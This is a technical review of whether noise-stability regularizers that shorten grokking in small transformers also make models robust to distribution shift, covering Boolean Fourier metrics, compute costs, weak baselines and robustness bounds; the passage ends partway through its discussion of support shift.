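# Do simplicity regularizers that speed up training also make models more reliable under distribution shift?

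## What simple input dependence, training speed and distribution shift mean

A neural network is a function with adjustable parameters that takes in numbers, such as pixel values or codes for words, and outputs a label or a prediction. Training adjusts the parameters to lower a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. Usually many different functions fit the same examples about equally well, and their outputs diverge only on inputs that were absent from training.

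A *regularizer* is an extra term in the loss that makes training favour some of those functions over others. A *simplicity regularizer* favours functions that depend on their inputs in a simple way. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) proposed one for transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, and found that it also shortened training in small experiments.

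They present the study of simplicity as a promising path towards reliable AI because they consider simpler functions inherently more interpretable and robust, but their experiments don't test robustness. They measure how quickly a network learns to handle new examples of the same kind as its training data, whereas reliability is mostly in question under *distribution shift*, when the data change between training and use. This can happen when a model is used with a new camera, in a new hospital or for a different sort of customer. Finding out whether the regularizers that speed up training also help under distribution shift requires separate evidence.

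Still, there is a decent reason to expect a yes, because a function that reacts little to changes in its input seems both easier to learn and more robust. It is more robust almost by definition, at least to random disturbances. The claim that it is easier to learn has some experimental support. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, on 40-bit strings with random labels. After each pass through the data, they estimated how often flipping one input bit flipped the output. That rate rose gradually in both kinds of network, so both learned simpler functions first, and the transformers ended up with less sensitive functions than the LSTMs did. This tendency to settle on a simple function among those that fit the data is called *simplicity bias*.

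In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) prove that when a transformer's output depends heavily on very many of its inputs, a tiny random change to its parameters will alter its predictions on long inputs. Such a solution occupies a very narrow region of parameter space, which they argue makes it hard for training to reach. Neither result concerns a regularizer, though. Even if networks learn simple functions easily, rewarding simplicity may not make training faster, especially if the correct function is complicated.

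### Measuring how an output depends on its inputs

The vocabulary comes from the analysis of Boolean functions, whose inputs each take one of two values. Here, a function f takes n inputs, each +1 or −1, and returns +1 or −1. O'Donnell (2021) explains most of the terms through an election in which the inputs are votes for one of two candidates and f is the rule that picks the winner.

The *influence* of an input is the probability, over random votes, that flipping that vote alone changes the winner. The *average sensitivity*, I[f], is the sum of the influences of all n inputs. It also equals the number of votes that could each change the winner alone, averaged over all possible elections. It is 0 for a rule that ignores the votes and n for a rule in which flipping any one vote always changes the winner.

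*Noise stability* measures how often the winner stays the same when every vote is subject to random error. Suppose the voting machine records each vote correctly with probability ρ and otherwise replaces it with a coin toss. The noise stability Stabᵨ(f) is the average of f(x)·f(y), where x is the true votes and y is the recorded votes. This equals twice the probability that the winner stays the same, minus one. A value of 1 means the noise never changes the winner, while at 0 the two results agree half the time.

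Both numbers are *simplicity metrics*, and both follow from one piece of algebra. Every function of this kind has exactly one expression as a weighted sum of products of its inputs, its *Fourier expansion*. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, a set of lecture notes, gives the expansion for the majority vote of three people:

Maj₃(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

The *degree* of a term is the number of inputs that it multiplies together, so there are three terms of degree 1 here and one of degree 3. Square the coefficients, add up the squares for all terms of degree k, and the result is the Fourier weight at that degree, Wᵏ (the k is a label here, not a power). Majority has W¹ = ¾ and W³ = ¼. The two metrics are then

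I[f] = Σₖ k·Wᵏ  and  Stabᵨ(f) = Σₖ ρᵏ·Wᵏ

These follow from how a product of k inputs responds when its inputs change. The product changes sign when any one of them flips, so its weight is counted k times in the sum of influences. For stability, the noise acts on each input independently and leaves it with a correlation of ρ to its original value, so the product keeps a correlation of ρᵏ.

When ρ = 0.5, each input has a one-in-four chance of flipping. A function that copies a single bit has all its weight at degree 1, so I = 1 and its stability is 0.5. Majority has ¾ of its weight at degree 1 and ¼ at degree 3, so I = 1 × ¾ + 3 × ¼ = 1.5 and its stability is 0.5 × ¾ + 0.125 × ¼, or about 0.406. The parity of three bits, x₁x₂x₃, changes sign whenever one bit flips. All its weight is at degree 3, so I = 3 and its stability is 0.5³ = 0.125.

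| Function | I[f] | Noise stability at ρ = 0.5 | Chance that the output stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Majority of three bits | 1.5 | 0.406 | 70% |
| Parity of three bits | 3 | 0.125 | 56% |

Average sensitivity and noise stability give the same ranking in this example, but they don't always. Under very light noise they carry the same information, because the slope of the stability curve at ρ = 1 is exactly the average sensitivity, I[f], as O'Donnell shows. Under heavier noise they can rank functions in opposite orders. For example, the majority vote of 1,001 people has an average sensitivity of about 25, roughly eight times that of three-bit parity, which makes it much more complicated by that metric. But its stability at ρ = 0.5 is about one third, well above parity's 0.125, which makes it simpler by noise stability. So a regularizer that rewards high noise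 stability is not interchangeable with one that penalizes average sensitivity.

Most real networks don't take inputs of ±1. Haris and colleagues extend noise stability to continuous inputs by mixing in Gaussian noise. The formula keeps the same form, with a different family of polynomials in place of the products. This is one reason they prefer noise stability to average sensitivity, which they find awkward to extend.

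### Few inputs, or only low degrees

A function can be simple in two senses here. In the first, few of its inputs matter, and a function that depends on at most k inputs is called a *k-junta*. In the second, only its low-degree terms matter, however many inputs those terms contain in total.

The parity of ten bits out of a thousand is simple only in the junta sense. It ignores 990 inputs, but all its weight is at degree 10, and its stability at ρ = 0.5 is about 0.001. The average of all thousand inputs, one of Hahn and Rofin's examples, is the reverse case. It is linear, so every term has degree 1, but it depends equally on every input. When rescaled so that its output varies as much as a single bit does, the average has I = 1 and a stability of 0.5. A function that copies one input and ignores the other 999 has the same values, so neither metric distinguishes the two functions, although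 they would behave very differently if something went wrong with that one input.

For functions with only two possible outputs, the two properties are loosely related. Friedgut proved a theorem, cited by Haris and colleagues, that a two-valued function with low average sensitivity agrees with some junta on almost all inputs. The guarantee is weak because the permitted size of the junta grows exponentially with the average sensitivity. The theorem also doesn't apply to functions that take many values, such as the rescaled average or the scores a network computes before it produces a label.

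Haris and colleagues used gradients to measure the influence of each token (a word or piece of a word) in trained GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B models, all small by current standards. The inputs were 256 tokens long. Only five to ten tokens each had a tenth or more of the total influence, so together they had at least half of it. But every token had some influence, so these models are only approximately juntas.

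### Counting training speed

Training speed here usually means how long a network must train before it does well on *held-out* data, which comes from the same source as the training set but isn't used for training. In some tasks this takes surprisingly long. A network learning to add numbers modulo 113 can fit all its training sums, keep failing on held-out sums for a long time, and then rather suddenly get them right. This delay is called *grokking*, and a regularizer that shortens it saves a lot of training. The held-out sums come from the same table as the training sums, so getting them right is evidence of ordinary generalization, but not much evidence of reliability under distribution shift.

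How much a method speeds up training also depends on the unit of measurement. Papers often count training steps, that is, updates to the parameters, but a regularizer tends to make each step take more computation. If a method needs a third fewer steps but each step takes half again as much computation, it saves no computation. The regularizer from Haris and colleagues requires running the network one additional time at every step, on a noisy copy of the input, so its savings in steps overstate its savings in computation.

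### Kinds of distribution shift

A *corruption shift* disturbs the inputs without changing their correct labels. For example, fog may blur a traffic camera's image of a stop sign, but the correct label is still "stop sign". *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) included fog in its tests, along with snow, motion blur, random noise and JPEG compression. Corruption shifts resemble the definition of noise stability more than other kinds of shift do, but only partially, because the noise in the definition affects each input variable independently, while fog dims a whole region of the picture together.

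In a *support shift*, test inputs come from a region that the training data never covered, as when a classifier trained only on photographs has to label pencil sketches. *OoD-Bench* (2021), which studies how test sets for shifted data differ from one another, calls this "diversity shift". Researchers often create one by excluding a whole domain from training and then testing on it. A corruption such as heavy fog could arguably count as a support shift too, but corruptions are distinct in that every disturbed input has a clean original with the same label.

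A *correlation shift* changes which features and labels occur together but leaves the range of possible inputs the same. Suppose the express parcels at a depot have blue stickers. A sorting network can learn to read the sticker colour and ignore the printed address, which works until the supplier runs out of blue stickers. The colour is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not after the shift. *DecAug* (2020) describes a laboratory example in which a model learns to take green as a sign of the digit 5 and fails once the digits' colours change.

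The parcel example shows a problem with any simplicity metric. A network that reads only the sticker may be as simple as one that reads only the service code, or simpler. I[f] and Stabᵨ(f) depend on how much the output reacts to the inputs, and neither formula uses the labels. Real data can also mix the kinds of shift. *DecAug* reports that the image collection NICO contains both a correlation shift and a support shift. Good results under one kind of shift don't guarantee good results under another. When Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers in 2020, robustness to artificial disturbances was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural changes between datasets.

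### Measuring reliability

Accuracy on the shifted data, the obvious measure of reliability, depends both on how accurate a model is in general and on how much accuracy it loses under the shift. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that drops from 80 percent to 75 percent under a shift and another that drops from 90 percent to 76 percent. The second is more accurate on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5. Better models usually do better on both kinds of data, so a gain under shift may only reflect a general improvement.

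Their remedy is *effective robustness*, a model's accuracy under shift minus the accuracy under shift predicted from its ordinary accuracy. They base the prediction on a trend line through 78 ordinary models. If models with 80 percent ordinary accuracy typically score 70 percent on the shifted data, one that scores 75 percent has an effective robustness of 5 points. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) notes that the trend is linear across many datasets and architectures once both accuracies are on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent.

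This correction matters especially for a method that speeds up training. If two runs stop after the same number of steps, the faster one will tend to have higher ordinary accuracy, and therefore higher accuracy under shift, even without any gain in robustness. The correction also depends on the choice of baseline models. For pretrained networks, *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) fits the line to models trained from scratch. For a simplicity regularizer, the natural baseline would be the same network without the regularizer, at several stages of training.

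A method can raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy under distribution shift. Taori and colleagues found this in models trained on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to cause mistakes. On a test that takes the worst of several neighbouring video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But among the ResNet-50 networks (a standard image architecture), accuracy on that test was on average 8.5 points lower than without adversarial training. A simplicity regularizer that is too strong could plausibly have the same effect, so a fair test should include the change in accuracy under shift as well as the effective robustness.

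"Trustworthy" can mean calibrated and interpretable as well as accurate. A calibrated model is right about 80 percent of the time when its confidence is 80 percent, and this should still hold after a shift. The two simplicity metrics don't ensure calibration, because it depends on the labels. A junta is easier to interpret, though, because a person can check its short list of inputs. That could help even when the regularizer hasn't improved accuracy. If the list for the parcel network contains only the sticker, someone at the depot can see the problem before the blue stickers run out.

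## Experiments on training speed

Haris and colleagues tested their regularizer on three tasks with very small transformers. For each task, they trained networks with and without it and compared how many iterations the networks needed to do well on held-out data. The regularized networks needed fewer iterations on all three tasks. It is less clear how much computation this saves. It is also unclear why the regularizer speeds up training, since the correct solutions to at least two of the tasks are themselves quite unstable under noise.

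### How the noise stability regularizer works

At each training step, the method first makes a noisy copy of the input. It goes through the tokens one by one, keeps each with probability (1 + ρ)/2, and otherwise swaps in a random token from the vocabulary. It then runs the network on both the original and the copy. Each run produces a probability for every possible answer. The method multiplies the two probabilities for each answer and adds up the products, which gives the overlap between the two outputs:

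overlap = Σᵢ M(X)ᵢ · M(Y)ᵢ

Here M(X)ᵢ and M(Y)ᵢ are the probabilities that the network gives to answer i on the original input X and on the noisy copy Y. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the original and 0.8 and 0.2 on the copy. The overlap is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. It would be 1 if the network gave the same answer a probability of 1 both times, and 0 if it gave a different answer a probability of 1 each time.

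Training then minimizes the ordinary prediction loss minus γ times the overlap, where γ sets the strength of the regularizer. A network can lower this combined loss by predicting the training labels better or by producing similar outputs for the original and the noisy copy.

In the definition of noise stability, (1 + ρ)/2 is the probability that a bit ends up unchanged, including when it is randomly resampled to its original value. The printed recipe instead uses (1 + ρ)/2 as the probability of keeping a token before any random replacement, so it adds less noise than ρ suggests. If the code follows the printed formula, setting ρ to 0.05 keeps just over half of the tokens, while the usual definition would keep only one in twenty and randomly replace the rest.

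### Results in iterations

In *noisy sparse parity*, the network receives a string of 10 to 100 bits and must output the parity of two or three of them, without being told which ones. Haris and colleagues flipped some of the training labels at random. With γ and ρ both at 0.05, they report a speed-up of about 35 percent.

The second task was addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by 113. The training set contained 2,000 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, or about 16 percent. With γ at 0.75 and ρ at 0.25, the iterations a two-layer network needed to solve the held-out sums fell from about 4,500 to about 3,300.

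The third task was next-token prediction on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The network had four layers and represented each token with only 30 numbers. It trained on 1,000 examples of 20 tokens each, drawn from a vocabulary of 500 tokens. The regularized network reached 70 percent accuracy on held-out text within 1,000 iterations, while the ordinary one took 4,000.

Haris and colleagues summarize these results as accelerations of about 35 percent on the algorithmic tasks and 75 percent on the language task, but the two figures are on different scales. The 75 percent is a reduction in iterations. The 36 percent they report for modular addition is an increase in speed (4,500 divided by 3,300 is 1.36), which is equivalent to 27 percent fewer iterations. If the figure for parity is also an increase in speed, it amounts to about 26 percent fewer iterations.

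### Savings in computation

An ordinary training step consists of a forward pass, which computes the network's outputs, and a backward pass, which computes how to change the parameters. A common rule of thumb is that the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. If a forward pass is one unit, an ordinary step takes three units, and the regularizer's additional forward pass raises this to four. By this estimate, modular addition takes 3,300 × 4 = 13,200 units with the regularizer and 4,500 × 3 = 13,500 without it, so the regularizer reduces computation by about 2 percent.

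Training with the regularizer may take more computation than the table shows. The overlap depends on the outputs for both the original and the noisy copy, and standard training software computes gradients through both unless the programmer blocks one. A second backward pass would raise each step to six units of computation, and modular addition would then need 19,800 units, 47 percent more than without the regularizer. Haris and colleagues count only iterations, so the table's estimates of computation are not theirs and depend on the rule of thumb.

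| Task | Iterations without and with the regularizer | Change in iterations | Change in computation with one extra forward pass | Change in computation with an extra forward and backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 4,500 and 3,300 | −27% | −2% | +47% |
| WikiText-2 | 4,000 and 1,000 | −75% | −67% | −50% |

Wall-clock time could look better than this. A tiny network rarely keeps a GPU fully busy, so processing the original and the noisy copy together may take hardly any longer than processing the original alone. A large model uses the whole GPU, leaving no spare capacity for the noisy copy.

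The language result still holds after the recount, since even the version that needs more computation halves the total. But the set-up is very different from how developers train useful language models. If each update uses 200 examples, as the reported batch size implies, 1,000 iterations go through the same 1,000 examples at least 200 times. Developers of large language models usually show the model most of its training text only once or a few times, which gives much less opportunity for grokking. An accuracy of 70 percent is also unusually high for next-token prediction, probably because the vocabulary is so small.

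Choosing γ and ρ also takes compute. Haris and colleagues found benefits on WikiText-2 for a variety of settings, so the gain is less likely to depend on one lucky choice. But getting the best performance took a thorough search, and trying even a handful of settings would use up all the compute that the faster run saves. This matters less if the same settings work for many later runs.

### Random variation and weak baselines

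Haris and colleagues used the same random seed for the regularized and unregularized networks in each comparison. This removes one source of difference between the two runs, but it doesn't show how much the results would vary with other seeds, and grokking times can vary enormously. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) reports that networks with well-tuned weight decay took 27,200 steps on average to grok, with a spread of ±43,900 across runs. With that much variation, a gap of 1,200 iterations between two runs would mean very little. The smaller networks in the noise stability experiments may well vary less, but only repeated runs could show that.

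*Weight decay* is the standard regularizer in these experiments. It shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which has a similar effect to an L2 penalty, a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters. It adds almost no computation because it needs no extra pass through the network. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that stronger L2 regularization reliably speeds up grokking. The modular addition networks of Haris and colleagues had a weight decay of 0.001, both with and without the noise stability term. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) used a weight decay of 1, a thousand times stronger, for the same kind of sums modulo 113, with the same learning rate. *How to Tame Grokking* compared five settings from 0.01 to 1, and 1 was the fastest. So a stronger weight decay might have saved as many iterations as the noise stability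 term did, with less computation.

A weak baseline can make a method look much better than it is. GrokFast, for example, amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradients, and its developers reported that it could make grokking more than 50 times faster. In *How to Tame Grokking*, GrokFast beat the baseline but took 372,100 steps on average, almost 14 times as many as tuned weight decay.

DeMoss and colleagues call grokking a sign of "improperly regularized training". If they are right, a regularizer that shortens the delay before generalization may only help because the original set-up was regularized too weakly, and it might not speed up a run that was already well tuned. The parity and modular addition results are therefore weak evidence about training in general. The WikiText-2 result has a similar limitation, because the network trains on so few examples so many times.

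### Why an unstable target is a puzzle

A regularizer that rewards noise stability speeds up learning of sparse parity, even though parity is very unstable. One would expect such a regularizer to help most when the correct function is stable. Haris and colleagues tracked noise stability in a network that learned sparse parity without their regularizer. Stability started high, because an untrained transformer's outputs barely react to its inputs, and fell towards the low value of the correct function. The fall began well before the network improved on held-out data. So the network has to become less stable to solve the task, while the regularizer pushes it to stay stable. Haris and colleagues describe the speed-up as unexpected and leave its explanation to future research.

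Modular addition is no easier to explain. At ρ = 0.25, the method keeps each of the two numbers with probability 0.625, so it keeps both with probability 0.625² ≈ 0.39. If it changes either number, the correct answer almost always changes too. A network that adds perfectly and is certain of its answers therefore has an average overlap of about 0.40, including the rare cases where the answer stays the same. This value and the others in this table assume that the noise replaces only the two numbers, and only with other numbers.

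| Network | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Gives all 113 answers equal probability | 0.009 |
| Gives the correct sum a probability of 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly | 0.10 |
| Gives the correct sum with certainty | 0.40 |
| Gives answers from a random lookup table with certainty | 0.40 |
| Gives the same answer to every sum with certainty | 1 |

A random lookup table, which gives each pair of numbers an arbitrary answer, scores as well as correct addition. The overlap therefore doesn't favor the correct rule over memorized arbitrary answers. Stability could still affect how a network moves from memorization to the correct rule, since a half-trained network implements neither, but for this task it is wrong to say that the regularizer steers training towards the correct function because that function is simpler.

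The case for favoring stable functions is somewhat stronger for sparse parity. A network can fit the training labels with a function of two or three bits or with a much more complicated function of many bits, which would usually be less stable. The correct function may therefore be among the most stable of those that fit, even though it is less stable than a constant answer.

### Confidence as a rival explanation

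The regularizer rewards confidence as well as stability. The network that gives all 113 answers equal probability is perfectly stable, because its output never changes, yet it has the lowest overlap in the table. A network that gets the sums right can raise its overlap from 0.10 to 0.40 just by giving the correct answers higher probability, without changing which answers it ranks highest.

When there are only two possible answers, some algebra separates the two effects. Let f(x) be the probability of one answer minus the probability of the other, so that f is 1 or −1 when the network is certain and 0 when it is undecided. Then

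average overlap = ½ + ½ · Σₖ rᵏ·Wᵏ

where r is the correlation between a bit and its noisy copy, and Wᵏ is the Fourier weight of f at degree k, as before. For a function whose output is always 1 or −1, the weights add up to 1, so the only way to raise the sum is to move weight to lower degrees, which means becoming more stable. A network that outputs probabilities can also be undecided. Its weights add up to the average of f², which increases as the network becomes more confident, so it can raise the sum by increasing all the weights together.

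For parity at ρ = 0.05, the printed recipe gives r = 0.525. An undecided network has an overlap of 0.5, while a network that computes parity with certainty has an overlap of about 0.64 for two bits and 0.57 for three. A network that always gives the same answer has an overlap of 1, but the regularizer doesn't simply push the network there, because a constant answer would do badly on the prediction loss, which matters far more here. With γ = 0.05, the regularizer can lower an undecided network's loss by at most 0.025, compared with a prediction loss of about 0.69.

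Confidence could plausibly speed up learning. On sparse parity, a network's predictions stay low in confidence for a long time, because no single relevant bit predicts the label and the prediction loss provides very little training signal. A small push toward confidence might amplify the first faint trace of the right pattern. The formula would also favour low-degree traces, since rᵏ shrinks as k grows. In that case confidence and stability would both contribute to the speedup, and the name "stability regularizer" would describe only part of the method.

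Some evidence also counts against this explanation. *To Grok Grokking* (2026), a theoretical analysis of grokking in a simpler kind of model, cites work from 2025 that traced the absence of grokking in unregularized networks to floating-point errors. These errors occur when a network's scores become so large that the computer rounds its probabilities to 0 and 1, after which the training examples provide no useful gradients. A reward for confidence should make this problem worse. But the unregularized networks of Haris and colleagues did learn to generalize, so the errors can't have seriously hindered them.

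The noisy copies themselves may matter too. In the modular addition task, about half of them would be sums from outside the training set. If gradients flow through the second pass, the regularizer changes how the network behaves on these sums without using their labels. It pushes the network's answer on each copy towards its answer on the original, which is usually wrong for the copy. This is unlike ordinary data augmentation, but it might still disrupt memorization.

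Replacing the overlap between the two outputs with the overlap of the original output with itself, Σᵢ M(X)ᵢ², would do much to separate these explanations. This rewards confidence in nearly the same way but doesn't involve a noisy copy, so it has no effect on stability and needs no second pass. If it gave the same speed-up, the stability part of the regularizer would be unnecessary. Another useful test would reverse the sign of the regularizer, which its definition allows, to penalize the overlap. If stability helps, learning should become slower.

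### Penalties on sensitivity

The method most similar to the noise stability regularizer is a penalty on the size of the network's *Jacobian*, the table of derivatives that measure how much each output score changes when each input changes slightly. *GrokAlign* (2025) adds this size, measured at the training examples, to the loss. This resembles a penalty on average sensitivity, but for continuous inputs.

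The *GrokAlign* experiments both raised and lowered sensitivity in networks trained on a version of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, that produces grokking. Lowering the Jacobian made networks grok sooner, and keeping it relatively high prevented grokking. Changing sensitivity in both directions gives better evidence that it affects speed than changing it in only one. Confidence is also a less likely explanation for the speedup, at least for this method, because penalizing the Jacobian tends to discourage confidence. When a network scales down all its scores, the Jacobian shrinks and the probabilities become less confident.

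Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, give a theoretical reason for the effect. They consider training sets so sparse that a network can adjust its loss on each example independently of the others. They prove that if the Jacobian and the constant term the network adds to its scores are limited in size, the best classifier reacts, at each training example, only to changes along the direction of that example. If the example is an image of a 7, making the whole image brighter or darker changes the scores, but a small change at right angles to this does not. They report that encouraging this property significantly speeds up training in networks that grok.

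Walker and colleagues also prove that such a classifier withstands the largest possible disturbance at the training examples before its answer changes, subject to a condition that rules out constant functions. So in their theory, the property that speeds up training also brings robustness, but only to small changes around the training examples. They warn that forcing the Jacobian to zero leaves the network constant within each of the regions into which it divides the input space, and its performance collapses.

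### How strong the penalty should be

Other regularizers favor simple parameters rather than a simple dependence on the input, so they provide less direct evidence about noise stability, but they do show how the strength of a penalty affects speed. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) divides training into two phases. At first the prediction loss dominates, and the network quickly fits the training data. Once that loss is nearly zero, the regularizer dominates and slowly moves the parameters towards a simpler solution. The paper proves that, under certain conditions on the loss, the second phase takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(αβ), where α is the learning rate and β is the strength of the penalty, so halving β doubles the length of this phase.

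The experiments tested this on addition modulo 97, with 40 percent of the sums in the training set. They used an L1 penalty, which favours setting many parameters to zero, an L2 penalty, and a nuclear norm penalty, which favours weight matrices that combine only a few independent patterns. For all three, weaker penalties led to longer delays.

The second phase helps only if the correct solution is simple in the way the penalty rewards. Notsawo and colleagues demonstrate this by trying to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements that each combine all 100. Infinitely many lists fit the measurements. With a small L1 penalty, gradient descent first found a wrong list that fit them, and much later found the right one. With an L2 penalty, it generally can't find the right list however long it runs, because spreading the values over many entries lowers that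 penalty. The error may still drop suddenly in such a case, so the curve looks like grokking even though the network hasn't found the correct solution.

In the L1 experiment, stronger penalties sped up training but made the solution less accurate, even without distribution shift. The final error was roughly proportional to αβ, which also sets the speed, so doubling the penalty roughly halved the delay and doubled the error. When the penalty was too strong, the error levelled off early at a high value, or the method failed to fit the measurements at all.

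In a lay summary of *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo and colleagues write that enforcing simplicity can make training take significantly longer. The apparent conflict with Haris and colleagues' finding depends largely on which runs are compared. A run that stops as soon as the network fits the training data is short, and continuing until a weak penalty produces a simpler solution makes it longer. If the run has to continue until the network generalizes, a stronger penalty shortens it, unless the penalty is so strong that it interferes with fitting the data.

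### Simpler networks without a clear gain in speed

*How to Tame Grokking* tested a penalty on the number of dimensions that a network's internal representations occupy. Networks with this penalty grokked after an average of 7,000 steps, with a spread of ±1,500, compared with 27,200 steps for the best weight decay setting. The greater consistency is perhaps more useful than the lower average, since a few very slow runs probably raised the average for weight decay a lot. The strongest weight decay tested performed best, so an even stronger one might have narrowed the gap.

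DeMoss and colleagues penalize the *spectral entropy* of the weight matrices. They take the singular values of a matrix, which measure how strongly it acts in each of its independent directions, and divide them by their total so that they add up to 1. The spectral entropy is then

H = −Σᵢ σᵢ log σᵢ

where σᵢ is the share of direction i. It is 0 if the matrix acts in only one direction and largest if it acts equally in all of them. They combined this penalty with weight decay and with random noise in the weights, and trained small transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. The regularized networks all grokked, while networks without any regularization never did.

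Their penalty produced simpler networks than the other methods they compared, including weight decay alone. But they don't claim that these networks learned faster than the ones with weight decay. Evidently, a regularizer can make a network simpler without speeding up training enough to be worth reporting.

DeMoss and colleagues also define simplicity differently. They measure a network's complexity by how far they can compress its parameters before its loss changes noticeably. This complexity rises while the network memorizes the training sums and falls when it learns the rule, because the rule takes less information to store than a long list of answers. A network that adds modulo 113 is simple by this measure, but its output depends on its input in about as complicated a way as possible, since changing either number always changes the answer.

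## What theory predicts for each kind of shift

A function that depends on its inputs in a simple way should withstand random corruption, and the proof is short. There is no such guarantee for support shifts or correlation shifts, where a preference for simple functions can lead a network to the right answer or the wrong one, and the training data often isn't enough to tell which.

### Corruption shift

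Suppose that a network has learned a function f of random bits, and that at test time noise flips each bit with probability p. The correct label is still the label of the clean string. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, use a simple bound on how often the network is then wrong:

error on noisy inputs ≤ error on clean inputs + p·I[f]

If the network is wrong on a noisy input, either it was already wrong on the clean one or the noise changed its answer. To bound the chance of a change, we can apply the noise one bit at a time. Bit i flips with probability p, and a flip changes the output with probability equal to that bit's influence. This holds even after earlier flips, because a random string with some bits flipped at random is still random. Each bit therefore adds at most p times its influence to the chance of a change, so the total chance is at most p·I[f].

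If a network has a clean error of 0.01 and an average sensitivity of 1.5, like that of a three-bit majority, then noise that flips 2 percent of the input bits raises its error to at most 0.01 + 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.04. If its average sensitivity is 3, like that of three-bit parity, the limit is 0.07.

The probability that the noise changes the output is exactly ½ − ½·Stabᵨ(f), where Stabᵨ(f) is the noise stability of f and ρ = 1 − 2p. The table compares this probability with the bound for p = 0.02.

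| Function | I[f] | Bound on the chance of a change | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 3 bits | 1.5 | 3% | 2.9% |
| Parity of 3 bits | 3 | 6% | 5.8% |
| Majority of 1,001 bits | about 25 | about 50% | about 9% |

The bound is almost exact for the small functions. For the large majority function it is far too high, because it counts every flip that changes the winner, even when a later flip changes the winner back. Low average sensitivity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for robustness to this kind of noise.

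A simplicity regularizer can improve reliability on noisy inputs only if the network is more sensitive than it needs to be, or if some loss of clean accuracy is acceptable. A network that computes three-bit parity perfectly still gets 5.8 percent of the noisy inputs wrong. Peters and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that parity is also the best possible guess from the noisy bits, so no other network can do better.

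For other functions, the best predictor from noisy inputs can be simpler than the true function. Suppose the answer is "yes" only if three particular bits are all 1, and noise flips each bit with probability 1/4. A network that computes this rule perfectly is wrong on 14.5 percent of the noisy inputs. One that always answers "no" is wrong on only 12.5 percent, although it misses every "yes" even on clean inputs.

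The bound also assumes that the inputs are uniformly random, and real data may be concentrated where the function is unusually sensitive. Hahn and Rofin point out that a majority vote is far more sensitive when the votes are almost evenly split. If 1,001 voters split 501 to 500, switching any one of the 501 winning votes changes the winner, whereas the average across random elections is about 25 such votes. Flipping 2 percent of the votes at random changes the winner about 46 percent of the time in the close election and 9 percent of the time in a random one.

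The bound also assumes that noise is independent across pixels, so it doesn't cover fog, which changes many pixels together. Independent noise hardly changes the average brightness of a thousand pixels, because the disturbances mostly cancel out. A network that relies on average brightness could therefore have excellent noise stability and still fail in fog.

### From noise stability to low degree

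Noise stability also limits which functions a network can have learned. Haris and colleagues prove that if the stability of f is at least 1 − δ times its total weight, then at most a share ε of that weight is at degree T or above, for any

T ≥ log(1 − δ/ε) / log ρ

Here ε must be larger than δ. This is the form in the appendix. The main text has the wrong sign on the logarithm, which makes the threshold negative.

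In the proof, noise multiplies the weight at degree k by ρᵏ, so it removes at least a fraction 1 − ρᵀ of the weight at degree T or above. It removes at most δ in total, so the share of weight at those degrees can't exceed δ/(1 − ρᵀ). With ρ = 0.5, δ = 0.09 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives log 0.1 / log 0.5 ≈ 3.3, so T = 4. A function with a stability of at least 0.91 therefore has at most a tenth of its weight at degree 4 or above. Haris and colleagues state the lemma for Gaussian inputs, but the same steps work for bits.

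A stability of 0.91 is a strict requirement at this noise level, though. The noise removes at least half the weight of every term except the constant, so at least 82 percent of the weight must be in the constant term. A yes-or-no function this stable gives the same answer to at least 95 percent of inputs. If the two answers are equally common, the lemma is useful only with lighter noise, where its guarantee is weaker. At ρ = 0.95, a stability of 0.91 only guarantees that no more than about half the weight is at degree 4 or above.

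Noise stability still gives tighter limits than average sensitivity for trained language models. Haris and colleagues used both to estimate how much weight the models had at degrees of about 15 and above. The limit from noise stability was almost ten times lower for RoBERTa, six times lower for GPT-2, and two to three times lower for BERT and Gemma.

There is a theoretical link between stability and training speed too, but it concerns the task and not the regularizer. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, prove that after t steps of gradient descent with noisy gradients, the error of a fully connected network is at least

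½ − C·t·Stab(f)^¼

In this formula, f is the correct function, and ½ is the error of a network that always outputs 0. C depends on the size of the network, the learning rate and the precision of the gradients. The theorem assumes that the two answers are equally common, that the noise used to measure stability is light, and that the input includes as many irrelevant bits as the function has inputs. If the correct function becomes 16 times less stable, the minimum number of steps doubles.

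Tasks with stable solutions can therefore be quick to learn, and a network that has learned such a solution will withstand noise. Speed and robustness go together here because both depend on the stability of the correct function. But the theorem gives only a lower limit on training time, so a stable function could still be slow to learn for some other reason.

### Support shift

A preference for low-degree functions can fail completely on inputs outside the training data. Suppose the correct function is x₁x₂, but x₂ equals 1 in every training example. The functions x₁ and x₁x₂ fit the training data equally well, and x₁ has the lower degree. When x₂ is −1, the correct answer is −x₁, so a network that learned x₁ is wrong on every such input.

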